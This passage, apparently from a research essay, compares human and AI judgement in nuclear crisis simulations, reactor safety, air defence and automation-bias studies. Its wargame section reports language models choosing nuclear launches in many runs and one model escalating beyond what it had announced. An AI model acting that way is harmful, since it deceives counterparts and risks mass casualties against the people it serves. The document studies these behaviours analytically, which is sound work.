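Claude Sonnet often brought up the moral cost of a launch when it reasoned in Japanese, although nothing in the prompt did. Some of its English answers did too. When Alpha was far ahead, it launched in 1 of the 13 English runs that used moral words and in 11 of the 17 that didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may explain the Japanese results, but he couldn't inspect the training data. Claude Sonnet also never launched in French when Alpha was far ahead, so Japan's history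 can't be the whole explanation.

People's moral choices can depend on language as well. In 2014 the psychologist Albert Costa and his colleagues found that people were more willing to push one man off a bridge to save five others when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. But a President reads warnings in his own language, while one model might advise governments in several.

GPT-5.2 took part in the last three studies, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

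| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Up to 40 turns, no deadline | 17% of games (includes threats to destroy cities) |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Deadline of 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games (includes threats to destroy cities) |
| Touchent | One move, with orders to win and no retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

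Anyone who wants to argue that the model is restrained, or that it is reckless, can find a study here to cite.

### What people choose in games and surveys

None of the three nuclear studies had human players. The nearest thing to a human comparison comes from older wargames and from surveys.

In a 2018 article, the American political scientist Reid Pauly examined the declassified records of 26 wargames that American officials, officers and other specialists played between 1958 and 1972. He reported that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Early computer players seem to have been less reluctant. Lamparth and colleagues cite a history of wargaming in the 1950s which found that replacing people with computer models made play more "rational" but led to more nuclear use. The usual explanation is that the programs had no moral values or empathy,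 but they were very different from today's language models.

Human players sometimes escalate too. In 1983 the Pentagon held a large secret wargame called Proud Prophet, which ended in all-out nuclear war, according to the strategist Paul Bracken.

Ordinary Americans are less reluctant to use nuclear weapons than Pauly's players were. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they preferred a conventional or a nuclear strike on a terrorist group's suspected nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. When both were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino, nearly 60% approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that would kill about 20,000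 American soldiers.

Whether the models look dangerous therefore depends on whom they are compared with. Payne's models seem reckless next to Pauly's officials, while the benchmark's models, which chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, seem very restrained next to American survey respondents. Both comparisons are poor, because Pauly's players faced different crises, decades ago, under different rules, and the survey respondents had to choose between two ways of attacking. The benchmark's models could choose not to escalate at all.

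A better comparison would ask models and people the same questions. Researchers could give language models the Syrian scenario word for word, but their training data may include the published results. Giving the new scenarios to people would be safer. Jensen and colleagues recommend doing this with experts, but didn't do it themselves because experts disagree so sharply that the study would have needed a wide range of them.

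Even with experts as a baseline, it would be unclear who the right people are. Experts in an exercise don't have a President's responsibility, and they know that nobody will die. The reluctance of Pauly's officials might have come from moral conviction, fear of retaliation, or not wanting to look reckless in front of colleagues, and only some of these motives would apply in a real crisis.

### Difference and quality

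The studies by Lamparth and colleagues and by Solopova and colleagues measured how much models differ from people. The other studies included only models, so they didn't measure this difference. A difference from people is a fault in the model only if the people chose well, and nobody has established that they did.

Winning a crisis simulation doesn't show good judgement. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games, the best record of the three models, partly because it escalated further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. In Touchent's game, launching was always the best move under the rules, so the models that launched every time played perfectly, but most people would rather take advice from a model that refused to launch.

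However, some of the results do say something about quality, even though there is no correct answer to score against.

The clearest flaw in the models' advice is inconsistency. On 11% of escalation prompts in the benchmark, a model's five answers to the same prompt included both no escalation and a nuclear option. It is hard to believe that these two options are often almost equally good, so at least some of that advice must have been bad by any leader's values. The same is true of a model that recommends a launch in English and opposes it in Japanese. A user could reduce the randomness by asking many times and taking the most common answer, but that wouldn't remove the effect of the language.

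People might not do much better. An adviser who gave their usual answer 85% of the time, with each answer independent of the others, would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time:

0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

That is close to the models' 43%, and such an adviser might seem quite steady to colleagues. The earlier research on experts and formulas found that professionals also contradict themselves when they see the same case twice. Nobody has measured how often they do this in nuclear scenarios, so the models' inconsistency is a weakness but not yet evidence that people are better.

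Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the new AI weapon was accurate and others that it wasn't, and varied how well its crew was trained. Good advisers should be more careful with an inaccurate weapon and a poorly trained crew, but neither fact significantly affected the choices of the human experts, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Only GPT-3.5 responded to the training. This is one of the few results that bear on the quality of the human decisions, and it is unfavorable to the experts. But with so few teams in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect.

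*AI Arms and Influence* provides something close to an accuracy score for judging an opponent's intentions, which can rarely be confirmed in real crises. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move, which could then be compared with the move the opponent made. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the actual move on the escalation ladder 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%.

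The score overstates the models' accuracy because the ladder runs up to 1,000 points, but all the non-nuclear options they chose lie between 0 and 100. A model that predicted a limited border raid when its opponent launched a full conventional assault would still be within 50 points. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average. The errors also came at critical moments. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, just before a nuclear attack that ended the game.

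People could take this test too, by reading the record of a game up to a certain turn and predicting the next move. Researchers could compare their scores with the models' scores and with the score from always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. For a fair comparison, some of the games should have human players, since models may predict other models better than they predict people.

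## Operators and automatic protection in nuclear power plants

Unlike advice in a crisis simulation, the response to a reactor fault can usually be judged against a correct answer, which is to stop the chain reaction and keep the fuel covered with water. Engineers have spent decades deciding which parts of that job to give to people. They gave the first minutes of a serious fault to machines, which regulators say are normally more reliable during that period.

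### How the work is divided

A reactor's protection system measures things such as neutron levels, coolant pressure and coolant flow. Many designs have four separate sets of sensors, and the system shuts the reactor down if any two of them measure a value outside its limit. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the system cuts the current or the power fails, the rods fall into the core within a few seconds and shut the reactor down.

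The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at about 6% or 7% of full power at first and roughly 1.5% an hour later. In a large reactor, the initial heat is around 200 megawatts, enough to melt the core if nothing carries it away. Other automatic systems therefore inject emergency cooling water when the pressure drops too far. The operators check that the automatic systems have started, work through written procedures to find the fault, and take over the long-term cooling.

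Designers can let the shutdown system act on weak evidence because an unnecessary shutdown costs far less than failing to shut down during a real fault. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs $2 million and a missed one costs $2 billion (both invented figures). By the threshold rule used earlier for launch decisions, the system should shut the reactor down whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2/2,002, or about 0.1%.

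### The 30-minute rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to deal with fast-acting faults automatically, so that operators don't need to act for about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that operators are most likely to make a mistake just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet know what is happening. ONR admits that the 30-minute figure doesn't come from a systematic study of how long operators need. It is a design rule that makes builders provide pumps and water tanks large enough that operators don't have to hurry.

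Western European regulators also use 30 minutes for reactors, but they count from the start of the fault, while ONR counts from the moment control-room staff learn of it. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, says a cautious safety analysis shouldn't assume any operator action until some minimum time has passed, and suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for work elsewhere in the plant. In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) sets out how to calculate and check such times. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the intervals in an earlier edition were minimums that a design must allow before its safety case could rely on an operator, not targets for how fast operators should act.

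Under the British half-hour rule, operators can still start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or repair one that has failed. But they shouldn't be able to switch off or turn down a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it. If faulty sensors were producing that signal, the operators would have to accept the result until the signal cleared.

British licence conditions still require qualified people to control and supervise any operation that may affect safety. People therefore remain responsible for the plant even though a machine can override them, so the question of who is in charge has a different answer from the question of who judges better.

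ONR accepts quicker human action where the task is simple enough. Its example is a crane driver, who is already paying attention to the load, has only a few possible faults to recognise, and can make any of them safe by stopping the crane.

### Estimating the chance of a mistake

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. Analysts break an emergency into steps, such as noticing an alarm, working out its cause and opening a valve, and give each step a probability of failure. They combine these with the figures for pumps and valves to calculate the plant's overall risk. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) says that human error drew little attention until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and dates the main American methods from 1983 onwards.

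The 1983 method, THERP, includes a simple estimate of how often a trained crew fails to diagnose a fault within a given time.

| Time since the alarms | Estimated chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---:|
| 1 minute | about 100% |
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |
| 60 minutes | 0.01% |

These figures rest mostly on expert opinion rather than measurements. For the 10-minute figure and later ones, THERP allows for an error of at least a factor of ten in either direction, though a probability can't exceed 100%. The figures still show why designers want 30 minutes.

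A later method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the effect of stress explicit. As *SPAR-H*, a summary of the method, explains, it starts with an error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure. The analyst then multiplies the rate by up to eight factors, including time, stress, complexity and the quality of the instruments. Barely adequate time multiplies the diagnosis rate by 10, and extreme stress multiplies it by 5:

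0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5

A crew in that position has a 50% chance of getting the diagnosis wrong. If the crew were under the same stress but had over 30 minutes, and somewhat more time than it needed, the time factor would fall from 10 to 0.1 and the chance of error to 0.5%.

Misleading instruments multiply the rate by 50. With barely adequate time and extreme stress as well, the answer would be 25, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are bad, the method therefore uses a corrected formula, in which *m* is the product of all the factors:

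0.01*m* / (0.01 × (*m* − 1) + 1)

With *m* = 2,500 this gives about 96%. That precision is misleading because the method's manual didn't clearly explain the source of its multipliers. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, later had to trace where the multipliers came from.

### Predictions against real crews

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) tested methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) at a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. Real crews dealt with simulated emergencies, and teams of analysts from several countries predicted how they would perform. The study covered nine human actions after a steam generator tube broke and four after the loss of the water supply that normally removes heat.

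The crews' performance depended heavily on what the instruments showed. In a straightforward tube rupture, 13 of 14 crews found and isolated the leak in the time allowed, but only 7 of 14 did so when a second fault hid the usual signs. In another part of the test, a relief valve leaked, and crews had five minutes to shut the backup valve. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve as "open" did so in time, but none of the seven whose indicator read "closed" did.

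The predictions were poor. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that they were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another case, with a spread of nearly three orders of magnitude. The results also depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) describes a further American study that included comparisons within the same method.

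The simulator can't check the small probabilities. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence, so nobody can tell from such a trial whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong. The NRC has since published another method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), which calculates the chance of running out of time separately from the chance of making a mistake when there is enough time.

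Reactor operators are some of the best-studied people who make decisions under pressure, yet expert estimates of how often these operators will fail still differ by factors of hundreds. Any estimate of how often a President or duty officer would misjudge a warning must be much less reliable.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought the valve had closed.

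After about two minutes, emergency cooling started automatically because the pressure was low. Within a few more minutes, the operators cut it back sharply. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising, and they had been trained not to fill the tank completely. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressuriser while the core was losing water. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the early stages.

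The leak continued for over two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the valve and had the backup valve closed. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling running.

The automatic system followed a much simpler rule than the operators did. It added water when the pressure was too low, which didn't require knowing about the valve. The operators tried to work out the plant's condition and got it wrong because a light and a level gauge misled them. This is probably the best evidence from the nuclear industry that a crude machine can outperform trained people in the first minutes of an emergency.

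It is less clear that the accident at Three Mile Island shows poor human ability. Engineers had designed the misleading light, and the Halden crews later failed in the same way when an indicator was wrong. Eighteen months before the accident, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so there was no serious damage. The crew at Three Mile Island couldn't learn from this mistake because nobody had passed the lesson on to them.

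New US regulations for advanced reactors require better information. Designers must provide "direct indication" of the state of safety equipment and a display of the main measurements that define whether the plant is safe, according to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

### Fukushima Daini

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 hit two nuclear plants on the same stretch of Japanese coast. At Fukushima Daini, all four reactors shut down automatically, but the tsunami flooded the pumps and power supplies that three of them needed for cooling. The plant still had one working outside power line, and its control rooms still had instruments.

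The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, and his staff had to work out which equipment had survived and how to connect it. About 200 workers laid some nine kilometres of heavy power cable by hand in little more than a day, while others replaced damaged motors. Masuda first prioritized Unit 2, then changed the plan when the pressure in Unit 1 began to rise faster. The crew restored cooling to Unit 1 shortly before they would have had to release steam to relieve the pressure. By 15 March all four reactors were cold and stable.

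No automatic system could have done this, because the designers hadn't planned for a flood that would disable so much equipment at once. But much of what such a system lacked was the ability to do physical work. With the pressure readings, a program might well have shown Masuda that he should switch to Unit 1, but people would still have had to carry the cable. Human judgement was better than a machine's for finding new uses for surviving equipment and keeping frightened people working, though it is hard to say how much either contributed to the success.

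Staff at Fukushima Daiichi, about 12 kilometres from Fukushima Daini, also improvised, using fire engines to pump water and car batteries to power instruments. According to Power Magazine, the disaster had disabled most of Daiichi's power systems, inside and outside the plant, and three reactors melted down. The plants' different outcomes probably had more to do with Daini's surviving power line and instruments than with the quality of the staff. Daini alone is therefore incomplete evidence of human resourcefulness, because improvisation at Daiichi wasn't enough to prevent the meltdowns.

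The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to diagnose a fault that the automatic system was already handling well enough, whereas those at Daini had days, knew roughly what was wrong, and had to invent a response. Even for this second kind of task, ONR warns inspectors that a safety case shouldn't assume operators will act quickly and correctly in a severe accident, because they have met such accidents only in exercises and limited simulations. Since Fukushima, American plants have had to keep portable pumps and generators for staff to connect in such an emergency, so that they can improvise without depending on whatever equipment happens to be available.

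### AI in the control room

The most informative recent test gave a language model part of the exam that human operators used to take. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) used 14 past papers on engineering fundamentals, each with 50 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%. The researchers chose Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on one workstation, because plants often can't send their data to an outside company.

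The untrained model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. The researchers then trained it on about 3,600 other exam questions, with explanations written by a stronger model, and let it look up passages in official handbooks. The best version answered 79.8% correctly and passed 8 papers. This matches what chance would predict, since a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right would pass about 58% of 50-question papers. The model was therefore close to the pass mark overall, and its passes don't show that it had mastered some subjects and not others.

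The test was harder for the model than for human candidates in one way, because 40 of the 50 questions on each paper came word for word from a public question bank that candidates could study, and the researchers removed those questions from the model's training material. But the exam covered reactor physics and equipment, not emergency procedures or the rules for a particular plant. Human candidates also had to pass another written exam and an operating test. Hwang and colleagues propose using the model to assist a licensed operator, but even for that role, the result is weak evidence about whether it would have noticed a stuck valve.

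Other researchers have connected a model to live equipment. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an electrically heated test rig on which GPT-4o receives current readings along with the operator's question. One sample question is whether it is safe to increase reactor power. The rig's software calculates the power and temperatures first, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The model still has to judge what counts as safe, and an operator who asked might find the answer hard to ignore.

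*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious design for industrial process plants, though not specifically nuclear ones. A language model proposes how to recover from a fault that the plant's normal control logic doesn't cover. A separate program then checks each proposal against rules or a simulation before it is carried out. This would catch many bad proposals, but the check depends on accurate information about the plant, and after a flood like the one at Daini, the simulation might be wrong about which pumps still worked.

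Regulators are willing to accept reactors that don't need human action to stay safe, but so far mainly where simple physics can replace it. The NRC finished new rules for advanced reactors in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The rules create a class of plant that must meet its safety standards without human action. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* adds that credible human errors must not be able to disable the safety features, and that an equipment failure must not make manual operation necessary. A reactor that cools itself by natural circulation could qualify. These plants will still have operators, but under a general licence instead of the individual licences operators hold now, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

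AI is much harder for a regulator to assess because its failures are difficult to predict. In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles that base the scrutiny an AI system needs on how much harm its failure could cause and how independently it acts. A model that searches maintenance documents could meet that standard fairly easily, but one that controlled emergency cooling would have to be shown to be as dependable as a simple circuit that has done the job for decades.

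### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Parts of missile warning resemble reactor protection closely, and other parts hardly at all.

| | Reactor protection | Tracking a missile | Deciding whether and how to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Yes | Yes | Only for the missile, not the opponent |
| Practice with feedback | Simulators and real faults | Test flights and some wartime launches | Exercises only |
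| Adversary | Usually none | May use decoys or jamming | Yes |
| Safe default | Shut down and keep cooling | Keep tracking | Wait, if forces can survive an attack |

The reactor record supports using software to track missiles, a task with known physics and plenty of tests. It gives much less support to using software to judge an opponent's intentions, where both people and machines lack the regular signs and prompt feedback that make experience useful. An enemy is also a bigger problem than a faulty indicator because it can design false signals to exploit a particular crew's habits. At Halden, all seven crews missed a leak because of one wrong indicator, even though nobody had designed it to exploit their habits.

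Someone could argue from the 30-minute rule for British reactors that nuclear retaliation should be automatic too. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, so under that rule a designer shouldn't count on any human action during the flight. A President with less than ten minutes to decide has less time than the operators at Three Mile Island had before their mistake became serious.

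But the argument is flawed because an automatic action is not necessarily a safe one. Shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice, and operators can restart the plant if the shutdown was unnecessary, whereas nobody can take back a launch. The reactor's protection system could reasonably act on a 0.1% chance of a real fault, but the leader in the earlier example needed a 91% chance of a real attack before launching. The closest equivalent to an automatic shutdown would be a system that prevented a launch until someone had confirmed the attack.

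Engineers also responded to the weakness of hurried human judgement by building plants that don't need it. The equivalent for a nuclear-armed state is to have forces that can survive an attack, so that its leaders have more time to decide. This is expensive, and some states may not be able to achieve it. But the extra time would help whether people or machines are the better judges, since both would have more evidence after an hour than after ten minutes.

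## People reviewing machine advice, and other grounds for human control

In a reactor emergency, the automatic system acts first and the operators take over later. In most plans for AI in nuclear command and control, software instead advises a person, who accepts or rejects the advice. This review makes the result more accurate only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

As a program improves, its reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly overrule, so review can lower accuracy. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time. A reviewer who catches half of its mistakes adds 2.5 percentage points to its accuracy, but if the same reviewer also overrules 5% of its correct answers, that takes away 4.75 points, and accuracy falls to 92.75%. With a program that is right only 70% of the time, the same reviewer would raise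 accuracy to 81.5%.

### Two kinds of mistake in air defence

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at an Iran Air passenger plane, killing all 290 people on board. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), the crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack. The airliner had been transmitting the correct civilian code but hadn't answered several radio challenges.

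Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, found that the crew had misread the Aegis combat system's data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The crew thought the plane was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, but it was climbing in a civilian air corridor. The mistake was passed up the chain of command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 mph, outside its usual corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

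In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. They write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. But newspaper accounts of the inquiry suggest that the crew misread the figures rather than disbelieved them. More trust in the system wouldn't have helped someone who thought it showed a descending plane, though a clearer display might have. The Pentagon planned to change the displays and to test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

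Patriot crews made the opposite mistake in Iraq in 2003, when their air-defence batteries misidentified a British and an American aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three people. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot then bombed the radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements. That matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 targets, if the other nine were the Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots apparently shot down.

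The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The identification systems had also performed poorly, and the batteries couldn't combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's remark that the problem was "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

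Giving the crews a greater role might not have been enough, because a crew with little practice and no separate source of information had few grounds for overruling the computer. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded.

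Relying more on the machine's data would probably have saved the airliner, while relying less on it would probably have saved the two military aircraft. Telling crews in general to trust machines more, or less, would therefore not have prevented both kinds of accident. Crews need a way to tell, in the few minutes available, whether the machine is wrong this time.

### Nine thousand people and some aircraft silhouettes

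Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it among 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

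Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners are slightly averse to algorithms, people with a little knowledge trust them too much, and people with a lot of knowledge come closer to the right amount of trust.

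The switching rate doesn't measure how often participants trusted the advice too much, because it includes switches to the right answer as well as the wrong one. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing should usually accept advice from a well-tested adviser. Participants could not have known that the advice in this experiment was no better than a coin toss.

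### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
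|---|---:|---:|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and background and trust in AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake, and their better performance in practice doesn't seem to explain the difference. They also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or machine, was described as having had "extensive testing" and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing.

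Kahn and colleagues count the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This is doubtful, because the advice was right in about half the rounds, so 44% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to what we would expect if every easier round with AI advice counted (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The figure therefore probably includes rounds in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI and needed no change. If so, the study gives useful evidence about how often people accept bad advice but very little about how often they refuse good advice, which also affects a reviewer's value.

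The cadets are also an imperfect stand-in for the people who would judge a nuclear warning. They were about 22 years old, had never commanded anyone in war, and took part for a tiny amount of course credit. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The public sample took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries instead of one. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but they say they can't prove it. The test also left out mistakes of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as could happen in a real missile attack.

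The cadets also had no time to get used to a reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. People might therefore scrutinize a program's mistake less if it had been right about every test flight for the previous ten years.

### Trusting the machine when it agrees

Senior officials usually face a vaguer problem than identifying an aircraft, and they face it in a group. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop on such decisions held by the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders. The participants, who included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three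 times.

In the first round, groups had only intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added an AI that pointed out where bias might enter a decision, without recommending anything.

Participants named seven biases that they thought especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis:

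- the illusion of control, or believing that one can fine-tune escalation and reverse it
- inherent bad faith, or assuming that an opponent's friendly gestures are tricks
- peaceful defensive images, or seeing one's own moves as defensive and the same moves by an opponent as aggressive
- perceptual bias, or filling gaps in the evidence with what one already believes
- interpersonal bias, such as deferring to senior or confident people
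- overconfidence in one's own judgement or systems
- worst-case thinking, or acting on an unlikely disaster because the cost of ignoring it seems too high.

Groups of participants tended to accept the AI's output when it fitted their expectations and to put it aside otherwise. One participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." Few groups described asking what the model assumed or how they would detect an error in it. Some participants also worried that a low machine estimate of the chance of war could tempt a leader to take more risks.

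Trusting a machine selectively can be worse than ignoring it completely. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 70% chance that an attack is coming and consults an AI that is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the leader's estimate should rise to about 95% if the AI predicts an attack and fall to about 21% if it predicts none. A leader who accepts the first prediction but dismisses the second will end up at 95% or 70%, so the advice can only raise the estimate.

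The workshop was too small and exploratory to show how common this pattern is. Pogrebna and Paul don't report how many people took part or any measurements of their decisions. All the groups played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third round could have come from practice. Many of the findings are participants' views of how leaders might behave, not records of what the participants themselves did. Still, selective trust is plausible because people treat human advisers in much the same way.

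### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together on tasks such as diagnosing disease or spotting fake reviews. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers had AI agents find and analyse newer studies of generative AI. The figures below are differences between average scores, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

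| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with whichever partner was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI help, but on average whichever was better, the person or the AI, would have done better still alone. The 2026 analysis covers 420 papers, but only a small part of them support this second finding, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Still, it is reassuring that the two analyses agree, because they share almost no studies.

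The average in the 2024 analysis combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
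|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. The people identifying birds could tell which of the AI's answers looked wrong. Those reading hotel reviews were close to guessing, so they were probably also guessing about when to overrule the AI.

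If the laboratory results carry over to nuclear warning, giving an officer the final say over a program that tracks missiles better could make tracking worse. An officer who understands faults and exercises better than the program could improve the judgement of whether a track means an attack. But researchers could tell which partner was better in the laboratory because the tasks had answers they could check, and nobody knows which is better at judging an opponent's intentions. Combinations look bad when compared with the better partner working alone, but a government can't choose that partner without knowing which one it is.

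Dividing a task between people and AI may be more useful than asking both the same question. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when each handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. In missile warning, software could calculate a missile's track while officers telephoned the radar sites and checked for military exercises.

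### Calling a second person

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple rule for combining human and machine judgements. A person and a machine decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides, so at least one person always supports the final answer.

If each person is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

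*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *hm*(1 − *h*)

The terms cover the case in which the first person and the machine are both right, and the two cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with the correct one. With people who are right 80% of the time, the formula gives:

| Machine alone | The rule | Majority vote of three people |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 89.6% |
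| 95% | 94.4% | 89.6% |

The rule beats the machine alone when people and the machine are about equally good, but once the machine is sufficiently better, including people's votes makes the results worse.

Berger and colleagues then tried the rule on six sets of real judgements, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and forecasts of world events. It beat a majority vote of three people every time, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the machine alone did better than the rule in all six, partly because people and machines often made the same mistakes. When they did, they agreed on the wrong answer and nobody called the second person.

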